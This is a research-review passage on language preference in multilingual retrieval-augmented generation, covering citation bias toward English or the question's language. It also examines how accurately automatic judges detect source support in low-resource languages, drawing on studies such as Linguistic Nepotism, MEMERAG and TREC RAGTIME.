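Choi and colleagues tested models in nine languages, with every source in the language of the question, and found that the models chose much the same sources in each language. A system that searches several languages at once also has to choose between languages, and it may tend to cite English pages even when Swahili pages support the answer equally well.

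A language preference is a tendency to retrieve, use or cite documents in one language over equally relevant ones in another. It is hard to measure because the documents being compared must be equally relevant. A system may cite mostly English pages because it favours English, because only those pages contain the answer, or because it processes the other languages poorly.

### Counting citations by language

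The simplest test compares a language's share of the citations with its share of the retrieved passages. Li, Luo and colleagues ran this test in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), using BordIRLines, a dataset of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. A question about Ceuta, for example, exists in both Spanish and Arabic. For each question, a retriever fetched ten Wikipedia paragraphs in the question's language, English and the languages of the other claimants. GPT-4o then chose a country and explained its choice in English, with citations.

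GPT-4o gave a median of about 36% of its citations to passages in the question's own language, for both high- and low-resource languages. Those passages made up 33.2% of the retrieved text for the high-resource group and 27.7% for the low-resource group, so GPT-4o cited low-resource passages somewhat more often than their share of the text would predict. But the citation share varied far more among low-resource languages, from 0% to 100%, than among high-resource ones, where it ranged from 20% to 60%.

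Small samples probably explain some of this variation. Ten of the 49 languages, including Bengali, Shona and Haitian Creole, have only one disputed territory in the dataset. Retrieval explains some of it too. For Armenian and Lao questions, the retriever returned only passages in the language of the question, so GPT-4o had nothing else to cite, while for Nepali and Haitian Creole questions it returned mostly passages in other languages. English questions were hardly a multilingual test, since 93.9% of their passages and 94.8% of their citations were in English.

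Citation patterns also differed among the high-resource languages. Korean passages made up 54.7% of the retrieved text for Korean questions but received 28.5% of the citations. For questions in traditional Chinese, passages in that language made up 34.1% of the retrieved text and received 44.9% of the citations.

Earlier studies disagree about which documents models prefer. Li, Luo and colleagues describe one from 2024 that found a bias towards English documents and another that found a bias towards documents in the question's language. Some earlier measures track how an answer's overlap with a reference answer, or the similarity of their vectors, changes with the language. None of these methods ensures that the passages in different languages are equally useful, so a preference for one language is hard to distinguish from a difference in the evidence.

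### Where the evidence lies

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that this difference in evidence accounts for most of the apparent preference for English. Translating a question into English before searching, a well-known technique, often improves the answer. Park and colleagues suggest this happens because the answers are available in English more often, rather than because models work better in English, which is the usual explanation.

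For 2,827 general-knowledge questions in 13 languages, English Wikipedia had the "gold" page, the one known to contain the answer, in 73.3% of cases, counting each question once per language. None of the six other editions compared had it in more than 1.4%. For Korean questions, searching with an English translation instead of the original raised the share of gold passages among the top 50 results from 15.6% to 24.8%.

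Park and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of supply from an existing preference score for retrievers. The score is based on how far documents move up the ranking after translation. For question language *q* and document language *d*, they calculated

adjusted score(*q*, *d*) = *s*(*q*, *d*) − *ŝ*(*q*, *d*) + *m*

where *s* is the original score, *ŝ* is the score that a regression predicts, and *m* is the average original score. The regression's predictors include the size of each Wikipedia, the length of its passages, the availability of gold pages, the number of questions about places where the language is spoken, and how often the retriever returns documents in that language.

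Before the adjustment, English documents scored higher than documents in the question's own language for five of the seven non-English question languages. Afterwards, they scored higher only for French, Italian and Spanish. For Korean questions, the score for English documents fell from 44.4 to 37.7, while the score for Korean documents rose from 42.2 to 43.4. Park and colleagues conclude that most of the preference for English disappears and that retrievers mainly favour documents in the question's language. Wang and colleagues found that rerankers favour both English documents and those in the question's language.

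The adjustment may remove real language preference, because one of its predictors is each language's share of the retriever's own top 50 results. If a retriever favoured English, it would return more English documents, and the regression would treat that higher share as a feature of the collection. Before the adjustment, the correlation between this predictor and the preference score was about 0.99, so the two are almost the same measure.

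The count of gold pages also favours English because the dataset identifies these pages by their English Wikipedia entries. A page in another language counts only if it is linked to one of those entries, so a Korean article that answers the question under a different heading would not count.

Even so, the argument is a good reason to distrust raw citation counts, since citing an English page is correct when no other page has the answer. But the adjusted scores measure retrievers, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the answer may have its own language preference. The scores also don't cover any language with as little text as Swahili or Bengali.

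### Translating one document at a time

To isolate the model's own choice, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, kept the facts the same and changed the language of a single document. They started with 270 English questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, such as how a phone's fingerprint reader works. People had already gathered relevant English documents for each question, about 3.5 on average. The test has four steps:

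1. Google Translate turns every document into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads the English documents and writes a short English answer, with at most one citation per sentence.
3. Three language models each pick the document that best supports each sentence, and an entailment model checks that the cited document supports it. A sentence stays in the test if at least two of the three models pick the cited document and the entailment model agrees.
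4. The model under test receives the question, the documents and one of o3's sentences, followed by an opening bracket. It has to predict the next token, which should be the number of the cited document.

Suppose document 1 supports the sentence "A fungus causes rice blast". The model receives the sentence twice, once with all the documents in English and once with document 1 in Swahili and the rest in English. The correct citation is document 1 both times. If the model cites it only when it is in English, the change of language must have caused the error.

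Step 3 left 792 sentences. As a check, six people rated 60 sentences for support on a five-point scale. Sentences that had passed the filter averaged 4.15, compared with 2.49 for those that had failed.

For *n* sentences, accuracy with the cited document in language *ℓ* is

Acc(*ℓ*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ĉ*ᵢ(*ℓ*) = *c*ᵢ]

where *c*ᵢ is the correct document number for sentence *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ(*ℓ*) is the model's most probable next token, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if not. The gap is

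Δ(*ℓ*) = Acc(*ℓ*) − Acc(English)

so a negative gap means that the model cites the document less accurately after translation. The table gives accuracy in the English row and the gap, in percentage points, in the other rows.

| Language of cited document | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-3 8B | Aya23 8B | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (accuracy, %) | 67.4 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 74.2 |
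| Spanish | −5.3 | −10.7 | −10.9 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −9.9 | −8.1 |
| French | −4.5 | −14.2 | −11.5 | −7.0 | −7.2 | −8.5 | −8.8 |
| Russian | −5.3 | −12.2 | −11.9 | −8.2 | −9.1 | −11.4 | −9.7 |
| Chinese | −7.5 | −13.4 | −13.7 | −9.5 | −10.8 | −11.8 | −11.1 |
| Korean | −5.7 | −12.9 | −17.8 | −12.7 | −8.7 | −16.7 | −12.4 |
| Arabic | −7.9 | −15.0 | −16.8 | −10.4 | −7.8 | −18.6 | −12.8 |
| Bengali | −10.8 | −21.3 | −32.8 | −17.6 | −8.3 | −17.1 | −18.0 |
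| Swahili | −14.4 | −32.2 | −37.6 | −28.3 | −12.2 | −18.6 | −23.9 |

Every gap is negative, and all but one (French for Llama-3.1 8B) are statistically significant. The average gap for Swahili is about three times the gap for Spanish. Differences in the available evidence cannot explain this, because the right document is always in the prompt and contains the same facts whatever its language.

The losses varied widely by model. In Swahili, Aya23 8B lost 37.6 points and Gemma-3 27B lost 12.2. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Llama-3.3 70B lost more than Gemma in every language. Gemma also lost less in Bengali than in Chinese, so losses are not always larger for low-resource languages. All six models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger current models may lose less.

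Ki and colleagues repeated the test with 818 sentences based on Wikipedia passages from MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval dataset. The average gaps were larger, at about 24 points for both Swahili and Bengali and 12 for Spanish.

The gap between English and the other languages was largest when the cited document was neither the first nor the last in the prompt. Most of the models were worst at citing documents in the middle even when those documents were in English, so a Swahili document placed there is at a disadvantage because of both its position and its language.

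### How the choice forms inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. A technique called the logit lens turns the state after each layer into a guess at the next token. Ki and colleagues used it to see whether a model favors an English document in earlier layers and switches to the correct one in later layers.

They found no sign of this. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first 17 gave no valid document number. Right and wrong numbers both began to appear around layer 18 and peaked at layer 22. From layer 23, the count of wrong numbers stayed about the same, while right numbers gradually replaced predictions that were not document numbers. Once the model had settled on the wrong document, later layers rarely changed its choice.

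Other models followed different patterns. Qwen-3 14B produced almost no valid numbers until its last three layers, and in Aya23 8B the wrong numbers generally outnumbered the right ones. The logit lens can show when a choice becomes visible as a token, but not what caused it. Either a bias towards English or poor comprehension of Swahili could produce these patterns.

### Questions in other languages

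A model that simply favours English should do so even when the question is in another language. To test this, Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new answers in each language from the translated documents. They then varied the language of the cited document separately from that of the other documents.

In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. So the models do not always favour English, but matching the question's language helped much less than it did with English questions. For Swahili questions with the other documents in English, switching the cited document from English to Swahili raised average accuracy by about 3 points, from 65.7% to 68.8%. For English questions, the same switch lowered it by 24 points. Llama-3.3 70B, the largest model, did best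 with an English cited document in six of the eight languages, though usually by small margins.

A model's preference for citing documents in the question's language can be useful. Jang and colleagues point to studies of multilingual search engines in which users preferred results in the language of their query. Citing a Swahili page for a Swahili speaker is a fault only if another page supports the answer better.

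### Preference or weaker reading?

A model can miss the Swahili document because it favours English or because it fails to recognise that the Swahili text supports the sentence. The gap in accuracy doesn't show which, but an additional test in *Linguistic Nepotism* partly separates the two causes. Ki and colleagues kept the question and the sentence in English but put all the documents in the other language, so the models had no English document to prefer. The table compares the average gaps for the six models, in percentage points.

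| Language | Other documents in English | All documents in the same language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| French | −8.8 | −6.4 |
| Russian | −9.7 | −6.6 |
| Chinese | −11.1 | −9.7 |
| Korean | −12.4 | −8.2 |
| Arabic | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Bengali | −18.0 | −10.1 |
| Swahili | −23.9 | −16.9 |

Removing the competing English documents recovered 7 of the 24 points for Swahili and 8 of the 18 for Bengali. Ki and colleagues take the remaining gaps as evidence that the preference for English persists, but these gaps probably have another cause, since there were no English documents left to prefer. The 7 or 8 points recovered are a reasonable first estimate of the effect of competition from English documents. This estimate could be too low, because filling the prompt with Swahili also makes the wrong documents harder to read and rule out.

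The rest of the gap probably arises because the model reads other languages less well and has trouble matching a sentence to a document in another language. O3 wrote the English sentences from the English documents, so the two often share words, and translating the documents removes most of that overlap. Ki and colleagues found that translation made little difference to the vector similarity between the cited document and the English question. But the model has to match the document to o3's sentence, and they did not compare those two.

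The gaps are also consistent with models reading unsupported languages less well. Aya23 8B had by far its largest gaps in Bengali and Swahili, the only two of the eight languages that it does not officially support. However, Qwen-3 8B lost 32 points in Swahili even though it officially supports the language.

#### Translation quality

Poor translation could produce the same gap, because a garbled document is hard to cite. Ki and colleagues estimated the quality of each translation with an automatic score and found almost no correlation between the scores and citation accuracy, even within each language.

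When Ki and colleagues used another translator, TowerInstruct-7B, the average gap for Arabic grew from 13 points to 51, and Gemma-3 27B's gap for Swahili grew from 12 to 37. They call TowerInstruct-7B the stronger translator and conclude that translation cannot fully explain the preference. However, its translations of the documents scored lower for quality than Google's in six of the eight languages, with the largest drop in Arabic. The choice of translator clearly affects the gap, even if small differences in the quality score do not. Some of the original gap for Swahili could therefore come from the translation.

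#### Questions and documents written by native speakers

MIRACL contains questions and passages originally written in each language. Ki and colleagues sampled 100 questions per language and translated the cited passage into English, leaving everything else in the question's language. All six models cited the original more accurately than the translation in all eight languages. The average advantage was 20 points for Bengali, 8 for Swahili and 5 for Spanish.

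This result is the paper's best evidence that weak reading is not the whole explanation. If the only problem were that the models read Bengali badly, an English version of the passage should have helped. But the original may have done better because it shared words with the sentence to be cited, which was also in Bengali, or because the English version was the translated one this time.

#### Whether the document influenced the sentence

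Ki and colleagues also used a method from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) to look for the sources that *caused* a statement. A source can support a statement without having influenced it, which Wallat and colleagues call a lack of citation faithfulness. If the model misreads a source, that source can also influence a statement it doesn't support.

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the prompt and records how probable the model's original statement remains each time. If *p* is that probability and *v*ⱼ is 1 when sentence *j* is present and 0 when it is not, the method fits

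log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

The weight *w*ⱼ estimates the influence of sentence *j*. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of trials low. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

In all six models, the most influential sentence came from the cited document most often when that document was in English. Documents in other languages therefore had less influence on the models, so wrong citation numbers alone do not explain the gap. But a model would also be less influenced by a document it reads badly, so the result fits both a preference for English and poor reading of other languages.

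The same ambiguity affects a test with complete answers, in which Llama-3.3 70B wrote reports from news retrieved in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When everything was translated into English, the citations fully supported 34.4% of the sentences that needed them, a measure close to ALCE's citation recall. The figure fell to 27.9% when the Chinese documents were left in Chinese, to 23.2% when the Russian documents were left in Russian, and to 13.3% when the Persian documents were left in Persian. These documents were not translations from English, so the loss is not limited to translated text.

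### A relevant document against an irrelevant one

Ki and colleagues also claim that a document's language can outweigh its relevance, and that models often cite irrelevant English documents. They tested this with 231 English questions from MIRACL, each with one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage on a related topic. For example, when asked how long the Omo River is, a model cited an English passage about how the river forms instead of a Korean one that gave its length as 760 km.

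The full results are much less dramatic. The table gives the percentage of correct citations when both passages were in English and when the relevant passage was in another language.

| Model | Both in English | Relevant in Spanish | Relevant in Korean | Relevant in Bengali | Relevant in Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.4 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 83.1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
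| Aya23 8B | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 62.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 96.1 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.4 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97.4 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.1 |

When the relevant passage was not in English, accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in one and rose in six. The paper's main text nevertheless describes the fall as consistent. Llama-3.1 8B was more accurate when the relevant passage was in Korean, Russian or Swahili than when it was in English. With the passage in Swahili, it cited the right passage for seven more questions.

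The average fall across all combinations was 3.6 points, or about eight questions out of 231. Swahili had larger falls in two of the small models, 12 points for Qwen-3 8B and 17 for Aya23 8B. But the average fall was about as large for Spanish as for Bengali, so the size of the fall is not clearly related to a language's resource level.

Guessing between the two passages would score 50%. A model that put language before relevance would usually choose the English passage and score below 50%, but all the models scored above 50%. The lowest score, Aya23 8B's 56.7% for Swahili, is close to what a model would get if it could hardly read the relevant passage and chose almost at random.

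When Ki and colleagues reversed the languages, so that the irrelevant passage was the foreign one, accuracy rose in 47 of the 48 combinations. They interpret this as another sign of English preference. The result could also arise because the model is less likely to cite a passage it reads badly.

In a version with non-English questions, accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question's language. This pattern was clearest for Bengali and Swahili, and for the models that officially support both. It is harder to explain by weak reading, because English should be the easiest language for these models to read. Some of their errors probably reflect a preference for the question's language.

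### Conflicting sources and newer models

The models in *Linguistic Nepotism* are small by current standards. The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests their answers. The researchers gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked each question in both languages without changing the articles. All the facts were more recent than the model's training data, and the researchers dropped questions the model could answer without the articles.

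In one setting, only the non-English article contained the fact. A model that reads Bengali badly, or ignores it when the question is in English, should do worse with the English question. Averaged over the five languages, three open models with 8 billion parameters were less accurate when the question was in English, by 18.2 points for Aya-Expanse, 15.9 for Llama-3.1 and 12.1 for Qwen-3. The five stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed little or no significant difference. When only one of the articles contained the answer, they generally found it whichever language the question was in.

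In the other setting, the researchers altered the English article so that it contradicted the non-English one, for example by changing a date or a name. The answers tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain this for the stronger models, because they had used the same non-English articles successfully when there was no conflict.

This is clearer evidence of a preference than any of the citation tests, although the preference is for the question's language rather than for English. As a result, someone who asks in Bengali and someone who asks in English can receive different facts from the same two documents. A correct citation would not reveal the problem, because each answer would have an article that supports it.

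## How reliably automatic judges detect support in low-resource languages

Researchers often use automatic judges instead of people to decide whether a source supports an answer. If a judge is less accurate in Yoruba than in English, its scores may show a false difference in how well sources support the answers in the two languages, or hide a real one.

### How a judge creates or hides a gap

A judge's hit rate, *h*, is the share of supported sentences that it accepts. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts by mistake. If the true share of supported sentences is *t*, the judge reports

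*m* = *h* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

The table applies this to three invented cases, in per cent.

| Case | True support | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80 | 95 | 5 | 77 |
| Language A, which the judge reads badly | 80 | 80 | 15 | 67 |
| Language B, where the judge is too lenient | 65 | 95 | 44 | 77 |

The system is equally good in English and language A, but the judge's scores show a gap of 10 points. In language B the system is 15 points worse than in English, but the judge's scores show no gap.

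Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the distortion by solving for *t*:

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For language A this gives (67 − 15) / (80 − 15), or 80%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs separate rates for each language. Applying the English rates to language A would give 69%, which is nearly as wrong as the raw score. To measure the rates, people must label a sample that includes enough unsupported sentences. The sample must resemble the answers under test, because a judge that catches invented dates may miss subtler errors. The hit rate must also be well above the false-alarm rate. If the two are equal, the verdicts are uninformative and the formula divides by zero.

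The correction is least precise for the least accurate judges. Suppose people label 100 random sentences and the judge scores thousands more. The corrected figure would have a standard error of about 2 points for English and 6 for language A. The share of the 100 sentences that people marked as supported would have a standard error of 4 points. A team with a poor judge and few labels may therefore do better to report the human labels alone.

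### Early detectors for short answers

Muller and colleagues tested several automatic judges against the human ratings in XOR-AttriQA. Each judge received a question, CORA's short answer and a passage, and predicted whether the passage supported the answer. The simplest, string match, accepts an answer if the passage contains it word for word, and rejects every "yes" or "no" answer. One entailment model used English translations, and a multilingual one used the original text.

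Muller and colleagues also tuned two larger models, mT5 and Google's PaLM 2, on the ratings themselves. They report using 250 examples, although their results table lists about 100.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AUC in brackets. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random supported example higher than a random unsupported one, so guessing would give an AUC of 50.

| Language | String match, original text | English entailment model, translated text | Multilingual entailment model, original text | mT5, tuned on ratings | PaLM 2, four examples in the prompt | PaLM 2, tuned on ratings |
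| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 87.1 (78.5) | 91.8 (95.2) | 91.1 (93.8) | 81.9 (71.7) | 91.5 (87.3) | 92.3 (95.0) |
| Finnish | 85.6 (78.3) | 91.2 (96.0) | 90.4 (94.6) | 80.9 (69.8) | 87.4 (82.1) | 92.6 (97.2) |
| Japanese | 90.4 (77.3) | 95.1 (95.7) | 93.0 (93.8) | 94.5 (64.8) | 92.0 (85.6) | 96.4 (95.9) |
| Russian | 87.5 (80.0) | 92.4 (96.0) | 92.9 (96.1) | 87.1 (67.1) | 90.5 (78.7) | 94.5 (98.2) |
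| Telugu | 88.6 (88.3) | 94.2 (95.1) | 93.8 (96.0) | 88.7 (78.7) | 90.6 (77.3) | 94.8 (96.8) |

Accuracy overstates how well the judges detect support, because most passages did not support the answer and a judge that nearly always predicts "no support" is usually right. In Japanese, the tuned mT5 was 94.5% accurate but had an AUC of only 64.8, so it could barely distinguish passages that supported the answer from those that did not.

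The tuned PaLM 2 and both entailment models scored well on AUC in all five languages and were not clearly worse in Bengali or Telugu. Tuning PaLM 2 on a few human ratings raised its AUC by 8 to 20 points compared with putting four examples in its prompt. The gains were largest in Telugu and Russian.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and judging a modern answer requires checking whole sentences, which may combine several facts or slightly overstate the source's claims.

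### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a general-purpose language model as the judge, without tuning it for the task. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 26 used a GPT model, 15 relied on a single family of models, and only seven used a model tuned or specialised for judging.

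In 23 of the papers, the researchers compared the judge with human judgments or known correct labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers reported no such check, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages. One of the three, MIRAGE-Bench, treats GPT-4o's preferences as correct in its rankings for 18 languages.

Only two of the 33 papers concern RAG. One is *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing judges. Native speakers wrote its questions in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Five language models answered them from Wikipedia passages in the same language, and professional native-speaker annotators marked whether the passages supported each sentence of the answers.

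Cruz Blandón and colleagues then asked four models to make the same decisions. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives results in per cent for a prompt that included the annotators' guidelines and asked the judge to reason first.

| Language | Supported, according to people | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.2-90B | Llama-3.2-11B |
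| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 65.2 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| German | 71.2 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 63.1 | 59.9 |
| Spanish | 65.7 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 59.0 |
| French | 62.0 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Hindi | 73.8 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 65.2 |

Three of the judges were most accurate in Hindi, the only language here that Cruz Blandón and colleagues call low-resource, and three were least accurate in English. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. For Qwen and the larger Llama, accuracy differs between English and Hindi by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

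The most likely reason that a judge could work as well in Hindi as in English in *MEMERAG* is that the English sentences were harder to judge. The questions and answers differ between languages. Annotators labelled 41% of the English sentences as logical conclusions from the passages and 9% as direct paraphrases, compared with 6% and 41% in Hindi. The only published breakdown by type is for French, where GPT-4o mini accepted 93% of the paraphrases but 80% of the logical conclusions. The annotators often disagreed about these labels, especially in Hindi, so the exact shares are uncertain. *MEMERAG* therefore shows that a judge can work as well in Hindi as in English on the answers it receives, but not that it works equally well in both languages in general.

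On the French sentences, GPT-4o mini had a hit rate of 87.2% and a false-alarm rate of 39.7%, while the larger Llama's rates were 92.5% and 66.2%. People found that the passages supported 62% of these sentences. By the correction formula, GPT-4o mini would rate 69% of them as supported and Llama 83%. If one study used Llama for French and another used GPT-4o mini for German, most of the difference between their results could come from the judges.

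Both judges were too lenient because they missed subtle errors. GPT-4o mini rejected 68% of the French sentences that added new information but only 27% of those that changed a nuance, while Llama rejected 33% and 17%, respectively. Adding the annotators' guidelines to a bare prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average balanced accuracy from 59.7% to 71.6%.

All four judges are from 2024, and stronger models would probably do better. Checking judges is practical, at least where trained annotators exist. Annotating 250 answers took about 25 hours in English and a similar time in the other languages.

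### Tests in African and South Asian languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested judges in 27 languages, including 18 African languages it classes as low-resource. The judges, four open models, scored translations, summaries, answers and maths solutions from 1 to 5, using nine kinds of prompt. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a good judge should have given them high marks in every language. For four of the five question-answering datasets, the judges also rated whether a supplied passage supported the answer.

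For question answering, differences between judges accounted for 25% of the variance in scores, and differences between languages accounted for 1%. Language mattered more for translation, mainly because one dataset contained system translations whose quality varied between languages. The judges usually gave the human-written reference answers more than 4.5, but Gemma 3 gave them an average of 2.29 with the plainest prompt.

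Translating the judges' instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma's scores by an average of 0.83 points across the tasks but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's largest drop was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Gemma's gain may be partly due to its unusually low baseline scores with the plain prompt.

The answers in the question-answering test were all human-written references, so the test measures only how often a judge rejects good answers. It doesn't measure how often a judge accepts bad ones, so a judge that gave every answer a 5 would look perfect. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings in African languages, but only for translation, not for whether a passage supports an answer.

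Wrongly detecting support may be a larger problem than missing it. One study in the survey of 33 papers found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when human opinions differed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Such a bias would make answers in low-resource languages look better than they are. Another study found that automatic judges and people agreed less when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia.

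Detection can look much worse when a benchmark uses translations. In *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish texts are translated from English, and a language model inserted one error into each. Models had to identify the type of error by comparing the altered text with the original answer or summary. They did best in English and worst in Hindi, the reverse of the usual pattern in *MEMERAG*.

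The low Hindi scores may partly reflect the test material. Translation makes the languages more comparable, but inserting errors produced more ungrammatical text in Hindi and Turkish, which Abdaljalil and colleagues tried to filter out. People also agreed less about the Hindi errors than the English ones, with a kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models had a correct reference text to compare with, whereas a citation judge has to find the relevant fact in a source.

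#### Detectors that look inside the model

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) studies detectors that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. One kind examines the model's internal activations or attention. Two others check whether the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. The tests covered English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

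The models' accuracy fell far more than the detectors' performance did. On naming the capital of a place, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about two-thirds lower in Bengali and Urdu. The activation-based detector's AUC was 79 in English, 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu.

The comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because an AUC of 50 is chance level, whereas accuracy on an open question can fall to zero. On multiple-choice questions in the humanities, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, the models' accuracy fell from 66% in English to about 42% in Bengali, and the detector's AUC fell from 79 to about 62. Both lost about 60% of their advantage over chance. The detectors were therefore no more robust than the models on this test, although they were more robust on factual recall.

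A detector trained only on English did not transfer well. On the capitals task, the AUC of the attention-based version fell to 52–56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training it on all five languages together raised this to 67–71, about as good as training on each language alone. Datta and colleagues used about 2,000 labelled examples per language. They could label the answers automatically because each question had a known answer, which is rarely true of sentences with citations.

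The whole test was closed-book, so it does not measure grounding. If a model confidently stated a true fact that was missing from the passage it cited, a detector of this kind would have no basis for flagging it. *MultiHaluDet*, whose detector did worst in Amharic, has the same limitation.

None of these tests compares an automatic judge's ratings with human ratings on cited answers in an African language, so the hit and false-alarm rates needed to correct a Yoruba or Wolof citation score are missing.

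### People and automatic judges at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, has had people check citations to documents in several languages. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot that began this work. Systems received a request in English and wrote an English report from news in Chinese, Persian or Russian. NIST's assessors judged whether each cited document fully, partially or did not support the sentence that cited it.

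The best reports scored close to 0.9 out of 1 on the main measure but only about 0.3 on citation precision. Unlike ALCE's measure, citation precision here is the share of citations that point to a document relevant to the request, so a citation can fully support its sentence and still score zero.

The assessors' work also shows that such labels can be noisy. The organisers used two methods to decide which documents were relevant, and the methods agreed on only 61% to 69% of documents, depending on the language. The systems' scores under the two methods still had a correlation of 0.9, so imperfect labels can rank systems reliably even if they don't give a reliable percentage for any of them.

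RAGTIME, the pilot's successor, allows a direct comparison between people and an automatic judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about a million news articles each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The reports are again in English. Assessors who could read the language of a cited document checked it against the sentence that cited it.

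A sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited fully supported it on its own. This is stricter than ALCE's citation recall, which judges the cited passages together.

The automatic judge was Llama 3 70B. The table compares its scores with human scores for the shorter reports, in per cent. The last system used only English documents, while the others could use documents in all four languages.

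| System | Automatic support | Human support | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| extractive_rag (highest human F1) | 77.1 | 55.0 | 22.1 |
| cru-ablR-PlaidX- (highest human support) | 93.4 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| cru-ablR- (highest automatic support) | 96.1 | 55.9 | 40.2 |
| las_ag_round_robin | 73.2 | 31.2 | 42.0 |
| WueRAG (English documents only) | 79.7 | 53.0 | 26.7 |

Across the 46 multilingual entries scored by both the automatic judge and people, support averaged 73% according to the automatic judge and 41% according to people. The gap varies between systems, so subtracting a constant from the automatic scores would not correct them. For example, the automatic judge put cru-ablR- 19 points ahead of extractive_rag, while people rated the two almost equally.

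The difference is large for WueRAG even with English documents alone, so foreign-language documents do not explain all of it. Because Lawrie and colleagues do not report support by language, and nearly half of the documents that extractive_rag cited were in English, the results cannot show whether the judge was worse at reading Arabic than English.

GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 ratings behind the "human" scores, because an error in distributing the work had left them missing. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were about 81%. The organisers found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' decisions, so some of the model's apparent errors may be in the human labels.

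Lawrie and colleagues then rescored the systems twice, treating all the missing ratings first as unsupported and then as supported. The scores with GPT-5 Mini's ratings closely tracked the first version, which suggests that GPT-5 Mini was strict. As a rough estimate, average human support would be about 60% if GPT-5 Mini rejected every pair with a missing rating, these pairs were spread evenly, and people would have accepted them as often as the rest. That is still 13 points below the automatic score. The published difference of more than 30 points may well be too large, but missing ratings probably do not account for all of it.

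Lawrie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming a solved problem", provided that systems include reasonable checks. The automatic scores support that conclusion better than the human ones do. Even in the entry with the highest human support, people and GPT-5 Mini together found that more than a third of sentences lacked full support. The strict scoring rule and the missing ratings make this figure hard to compare with other studies, but it is too high for a problem that is nearly solved. None of the four languages is low-resource, so the results give even less reason for confidence about Yoruba or Wolof.

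### Judging the original or a translation

A judge that performs poorly in Bengali could instead assess English translations of the answer and its source. Muller and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the two approaches, testing the same model on original and translated text. The model, another version of mT5 trained on question answering in English and the five test languages, was 1 to 5 points more accurate on the original text in every language.

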